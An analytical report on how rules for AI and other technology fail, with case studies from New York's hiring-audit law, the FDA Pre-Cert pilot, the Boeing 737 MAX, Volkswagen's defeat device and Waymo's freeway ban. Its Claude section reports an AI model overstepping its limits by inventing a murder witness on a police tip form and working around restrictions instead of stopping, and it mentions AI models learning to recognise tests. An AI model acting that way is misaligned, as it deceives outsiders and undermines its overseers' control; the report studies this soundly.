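The framework fitted the loan-risk model better because the lender could check the model's scores and thresholds. In the case about excessive reliance on the assistant, 16 of the 20 answers met the standard for fit, but none met the standard for reducing risk.

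The difference between the roles follows partly from how Simons and Broniatowski defined good governance. The scorer gave credit for connecting a warning to someone with authority, which a top executive already has. They say the study doesn't predict how real staff would behave, but it does suggest that an inspector could usefully ask whether the person who would notice the refund agent going wrong is allowed to stop it.

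### The auditors who blame missing procedures

Eticas, the firm behind the New York compliance tool, has a more favourable view of procedures. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) calls governance "the primary failure mode in real incidents". The firm argues that AI systems discriminate because no process required anyone to check them for fairness before use, not because bias is impossible to solve.

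If this is right, procedures deserve more attention than Simons and Broniatowski's results suggest. Both accounts could be true, though, since many organisations may lack any testing procedure while others have one whose findings never reach anyone with the power to act. Neither source can show which problem is more common. Eticas draws on its audits of more than fifty systems in twelve sectors, but doesn't count incidents and their causes. It also sells audits, and auditors who look for missing procedures will tend to find them.

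The claim also doesn't settle what the law should require. If a hiring tool discriminates because nobody tested it, a legislator could require a test or set a minimum impact ratio for the tool. A minimum ratio is a performance standard, and the employer would have to test the tool anyway to know whether it complied.

Eticas's own worked example tests a system, using published results for an early version of GPT-4 to grade the risk that a model reveals email addresses from its conversation. The model revealed none when the attacker simply asked, but it did so 51% of the time after the attacker showed it one example of an address being revealed, and 84% of the time after three examples. Reviewing the developer's privacy policy could not have produced these figures. Eticas has so far applied its full grading method to parts of two areas, privacy and bias, but not to governance, the area it considers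 most important.

### Bad procedures or bad enforcement

A low compliance rate may mean that a procedure doesn't work, or only that nobody enforced it. New York's law has both problems.

| What went wrong in New York | Would better enforcement fix it? |
|---|---|
| Complaints did not reach the department | Yes |
| The department missed faults in published audits | Yes, if it had expert staff |
| Employers decided for themselves that the law did not apply | Partly, because an inspector could ask for proof, but the answer depends on how managers weigh a score |
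| An employer could publish a poor ratio and keep using the tool | No, because the law sets no minimum |

A system requirement would have fixed only the last of these problems. If the city had required an impact ratio of at least 0.8 but still lost three quarters of the complaints, many employers could have ignored that requirement too. New York's weak results are therefore a reason to distrust unenforced rules, whether they regulate procedures or systems. They count against the procedure only where an employer could follow it perfectly and still use a biased tool.

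The city may soon provide better evidence, because DCWP agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full, including closer reviews of bias audits and demonstrations of the tools. If more employers then published audits but the tools remained as biased as before, the law's design would be at fault. However, DCWP declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody has complained about, so employers that publish nothing may still go undetected.

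## Cases in which procedures or system limits failed

Investigators have traced some failures of rules step by step. A single case can reveal a way of failing that nobody had considered, but not how often it happens, because investigators and journalists pay far more attention to failures than to the times when a rule worked.

Two of the five cases below concern conventional software in aircraft and car engines. Engineers can read such software line by line, so the difficulty of understanding trained networks can't explain those two failures.

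### The FDA's attempt to assess developers

The FDA normally reviews medical software one product at a time, under a legal framework that dates from 1976, although some developers update their products constantly. In July 2017 it began piloting a different approach, called Pre-Cert. The agency would first appraise a developer's "culture of quality and organizational excellence". If the developer did well, this appraisal would replace part of the review of each product, and the FDA would monitor how the products performed in use.

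The pilot ended in September 2022. In its final report, FDA's *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), the agency concluded that the approach was "not practical to implement" under its existing legal powers. Several of the obstacles had little to do with whether the idea was sound:

- The pilot had only nine participants, because an American agency needs approval from the government's budget office before it collects identical information from ten or more.
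- The FDA could use only one route to approval, for new types of device, so few products were eligible.
- Any special conditions it set for a participant's product would also have applied to equivalent products from companies it had never appraised.
- It could not make participants hand over information that the law did not already require.

At least one outside expert warned the FDA early on that it lacked the authority to run the Pre-Cert scheme in full, according to RAPS's *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report*.

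The pilot is therefore weak evidence that assessing organisations doesn't work. It is not a case of harm either, because every product in the test also went through the ordinary review. But the FDA learned something about what an appraisal can replace.

The FDA had not fixed its criteria in advance, and the first appraisals were too vague to support a decision. The agency also collected 250 indicators and metrics, in categories such as complaints, defects and withdrawn releases. It learned more from evidence of how well a developer's processes worked over time than from a review of the written procedures alone. An inspector of the online shop might similarly learn more from the number of bad refunds that reviewers caught last month than from the document describing their duties.

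The FDA found that an appraisal could not replace product-specific reviews of clinical performance and cybersecurity for every moderate-risk device, though the wording leaves open that it might be enough for some. Even for low-risk devices, the agency wanted further work before relying on an appraisal alone.

Clinical performance is hard to judge by appraising the developer. A developer with excellent procedures could still train a skin cancer app mostly on pictures of pale skin. A good developer is less likely to make this mistake, but a reviewer can only rule it out by checking the app's results on darker skin. The FDA still thought appraisals could shorten product reviews by letting reviewers concentrate on what an appraisal can't reveal.

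### The Boeing 737 MAX

Before an airline can fly a new model of aircraft, the manufacturer must show that the aircraft meets federal safety standards. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegates part of the checking to the manufacturer's employees, who know the design best. The manufacturer must also estimate how serious the consequences of each possible failure would be, and that estimate determines how much protection the design needs.

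The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and this changed how it handled. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was pointing too high. The danger developed in several steps:

1. The first version of MCAS worked only at high speed and could move the stabiliser, the horizontal surface on the tail, by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. Boeing later extended it to low speeds and raised the figure to 2.5 degrees.
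2. MCAS took its reading from one sensor, although the aircraft had two.
3. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise and counter a mistaken activation within about four seconds. A committee of the US House of Representatives reported in 2020 that one of Boeing's own test pilots had needed more than ten seconds in a simulator, and had found the result catastrophic.
4. Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

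The FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. In October 2018, a faulty sensor reading repeatedly triggered MCAS, the aircraft's automated flight-control software, on a flight from Jakarta. The same thing happened in Ethiopia in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

An international panel of aviation authorities found that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess independently whether Boeing's checks were adequate. Because the FAA had delegated checks to Boeing, the people who knew the most about the system worked for the company seeking approval.

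FAA guidance already required aircraft to be designed so that no single failure could cause a catastrophe. But Boeing had rated a mistaken activation of the 737 MAX's MCAS software as less than catastrophic, so on paper it was acceptable for the software to rely on one sensor. Because of this poor judgement inside the company, the rule that would have protected the passengers was not applied. Having a system requirement was therefore not enough to prevent the failure.

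Strict rules for software would not necessarily have helped either. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) explains that, for the most critical software, the aviation standard DO-178C requires engineers to trace every piece of code back to a requirement and every requirement forward to a test. MCAS could pass such a check because the software did what Boeing had specified, even though the specification was dangerous.

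The standard also requires evidence to pass review by someone other than the person who produced it, but the reviewer can be a colleague. Zietsman adds that more critical software requires a more independent reviewer. If a manufacturer underestimates a hazard, the software that could cause it therefore also gets less independent review.

After the first Boeing 737 MAX crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix the design could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's roughly 45-year lifetime, or one every three years. It allowed flights to continue while Boeing worked on new software, and the second crash came about three months after the estimate. Regulators then grounded the aircraft, in the United States for 20 months. In the corrected version, MCAS compares both sensors, activates only once each time the nose rises too far, and can't overpower the pilot. Pilots also receive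 simulator training. In December 2020, Congress gave the FAA more control over the manufacturers' employees who carry out work it delegates.

### Volkswagen's diesel cars

A US performance standard limited the diesel cars Volkswagen sold there to 0.07 grams of nitrogen oxides per mile, measured in a laboratory while the car followed a fixed pattern of speeds on rollers. American law also banned "defeat devices", which weaken a car's pollution controls in normal driving without a legitimate reason.

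Volkswagen's engine software could recognise an emissions test because the test was always much the same. It used signals such as speed, air pressure, how long the engine had been running and the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves when a car is on rollers. If the signals matched a test, the software ran the pollution controls fully. On the road it cut them back, and emissions rose to as much as 40 times the limit.

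The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group, exposed the problem by paying for emissions tests on ordinary roads. In 2013 a team from West Virginia University fitted three diesel cars with portable instruments and drove them. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed within it. The BMW's result suggested that diesel cars could meet the standard outside the laboratory.

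California's regulator followed up on the findings, and Volkswagen blamed technical faults. In December 2014 Volkswagen recalled cars to update their software, but the regulator retested them and found that emissions were still too high. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, when regulators were threatening not to approve its next diesel models. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software used in the deception, and Volkswagen had been selling such cars in the United States for seven years.

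The test was weak because the carmaker could predict it, although the limit on nitrogen oxides was clear and the measuring instruments worked. Since September 2017, the European Union has also required new types of car to pass a road test.

A dishonest online shop could copy Volkswagen's trick by enforcing the 200-euro limit only on the inspector's accounts. The inspector could guard against this by testing through ordinary customer accounts and checking the bank statement, which includes payments made when nobody was testing. Volkswagen's engineers had to write the deceptive code, which later served as evidence against the company, but an AI model can learn to recognise tests without anyone programming it to.

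### Claude and the false police tip

In July 2026 Anthropic was running an automated test in which Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, invented tasks on randomly selected web pages and carried them out. On 18 July the model reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and used the tip form to report seeing someone who matched the description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) notes that the page contained no description.

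Anthropic had told Claude not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not told it to avoid forms. Claude may therefore have broken no explicit instruction when it invented a murder witness, though almost anyone given the same list would have understood that this was not allowed. Anthropic was relying on Claude's trained behaviour to cover whatever the list omitted, and that safeguard failed in this case.

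Detection also failed. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police nine days later, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The police called the delay "unacceptable". They had not noticed the tip themselves because it was marked as spam in the website's records. An ordinary spam filter had kept investigators from spending time on it, but a more convincing tip might have got through.

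Anthropic found the tip without help from the police, so it must have had some record of what the model did, but the record was of little use until somebody looked at it. A legal duty to keep logs would not have shortened the delay, though a duty to review them within a week might have.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the tip alongside other incidents, some of them on websites run by federal, state and local government agencies. The company says that the cases it has identified had minimal impact and were much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it reported in July and September. In most of these cases, Claude could not complete a task as given and worked around a restriction "instead of stopping", as Anthropic put it (quoted in Associated Press, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). This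 pattern is worrying for any rule that exists only as an instruction. However, nearly all the information comes from Anthropic, and its review could have missed other cases.

Anthropic shut down the test process responsible and added a validation step for future tests. It also turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. The company is changing its training too, but says only that this should make further misbehaviour less likely. Removing internet access takes effect immediately and doesn't depend on how the model tends to behave.

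Removing live internet access makes an evaluation less like real use, so good results may be less informative. It also protects outsiders only from Anthropic's internal evaluations, and customers' agents still need the internet to do their work. A narrower limit might suit those agents better, such as a browser that can read pages freely but needs a person's approval before it submits a form. That would have stopped the false tip, but it would also interrupt someone whenever an agent had a form to send.

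### Waymo's cars on California's freeways

California requires companies that carry passengers in driverless cars to have a permit and to certify that the cars are designed to obey traffic law. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on Highway 101, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). In another incident, on Highway 280, a driver filmed a Waymo car trying to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic.

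On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from freeways. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that the department cited "recurring incursions" into construction zones, which had continued despite earlier corrective actions and restrictions. Waymo said that nobody was hurt on Highway 101 and that its cars hit nothing there.

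So the state had already tried letting the company correct the fault. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that this was the second time in 2026 that Waymo had halted freeway rides in California over safety problems. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the new restriction will remain until Waymo has corrected the issues. Waymo also stopped its freeway rides in other states, where the order did not apply. Carscoops reported that by 30 November Waymo had issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix.

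Limiting where a system may operate has practical advantages. The department did not need to know why the software misread construction zones, and anyone can see whether a driverless Waymo is on a freeway. The department could also keep the cars off freeways without stopping the city service, which would have been impossible if its only power had been to cancel the permit.

Waymo's overall record remained good. In its own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, which Fortune reported in November, its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. An average over so many miles can hide a serious problem in a rare situation. Suppose that one mile in 10,000 runs through a freeway construction zone, and that the cars injure people there at 100 times the human rate. Relative to human drivers, those miles would add only

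$$0.0001 \times 100 = 0.01$$

to the overall injury rate. Waymo would report 82% fewer injury crashes instead of 83%.

The good average still matters in judging the ban. If passengers who can't take a Waymo on the freeway ride in human-driven cars instead, the ban could cause more injuries than it prevents. To find out, the department would need Waymo's record on freeways alone, ideally with construction zones listed separately.

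### Comparing the five cases

| Case | What failed | Who noticed | How long it took | What fixed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA pilot | Assessment of the developer, as a substitute for part of the product review | The FDA | Five years, with no known harm | Ordinary product reviews, which had never stopped |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Hazard assessment and checks delegated to the maker | Crash investigators | Nearly 20 months from approval to the first crash, 24 to the grounding | New software, pilot training and closer supervision |
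| Volkswagen | A performance standard with a predictable test | University researchers | About seven years from the first American sales to the admission | Buybacks and repairs, and road tests in Europe |
| Anthropic | Instructions, trained behaviour and monitoring | Anthropic | 72 days, and nine more to tell the police | No live internet in internal evaluations, and a validation step |
| Waymo | The driving software, and earlier corrections to it | State officials and a driver with a camera | Six days from the Highway 101 incident to the ban, after earlier incursions | A ban from freeways until Waymo corrects the fault |

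Procedures and system requirements both appear in the second column, but counting them would not show which is less reliable, because nobody has totals for how many firms follow each kind of rule for AI. If journalists learned of 20 failures among 10,000 firms following procedure rules and two among 100 firms following limit rules, the failure rates would be 0.2% and 2%. The limit rules would be ten times as likely to fail, despite having fewer reported failures.

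Reports of failures also leave out those that nobody detected. If the university team had chosen three other cars in 2013, Volkswagen might have been counted as a success for performance standards for several more years. It is hard to say whether leaving out undetected failures distorts the picture more than leaving out the rules that worked.

How quickly people noticed each failure seems to have depended more on whether outsiders could see the result than on the kind of rule. Anyone driving past can see a car in a closed lane, but nitrogen oxides are invisible without instruments, and until September the false tip existed only in Anthropic's records and a spam folder.

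In the four cases where a product misbehaved, the remedy changed the product or restricted where it could operate. This supports system requirements somewhat, but less than it may seem to, because engineers can usually write a rule against a fault once it is known, and the public expects them to. The 737 MAX now compares two sensors to protect passengers from one bad reading, but this would not protect them from a different hazard that Boeing rated too low. Finding that hazard depends on the people who assess the design, which is why Congress also changed how they are supervised.
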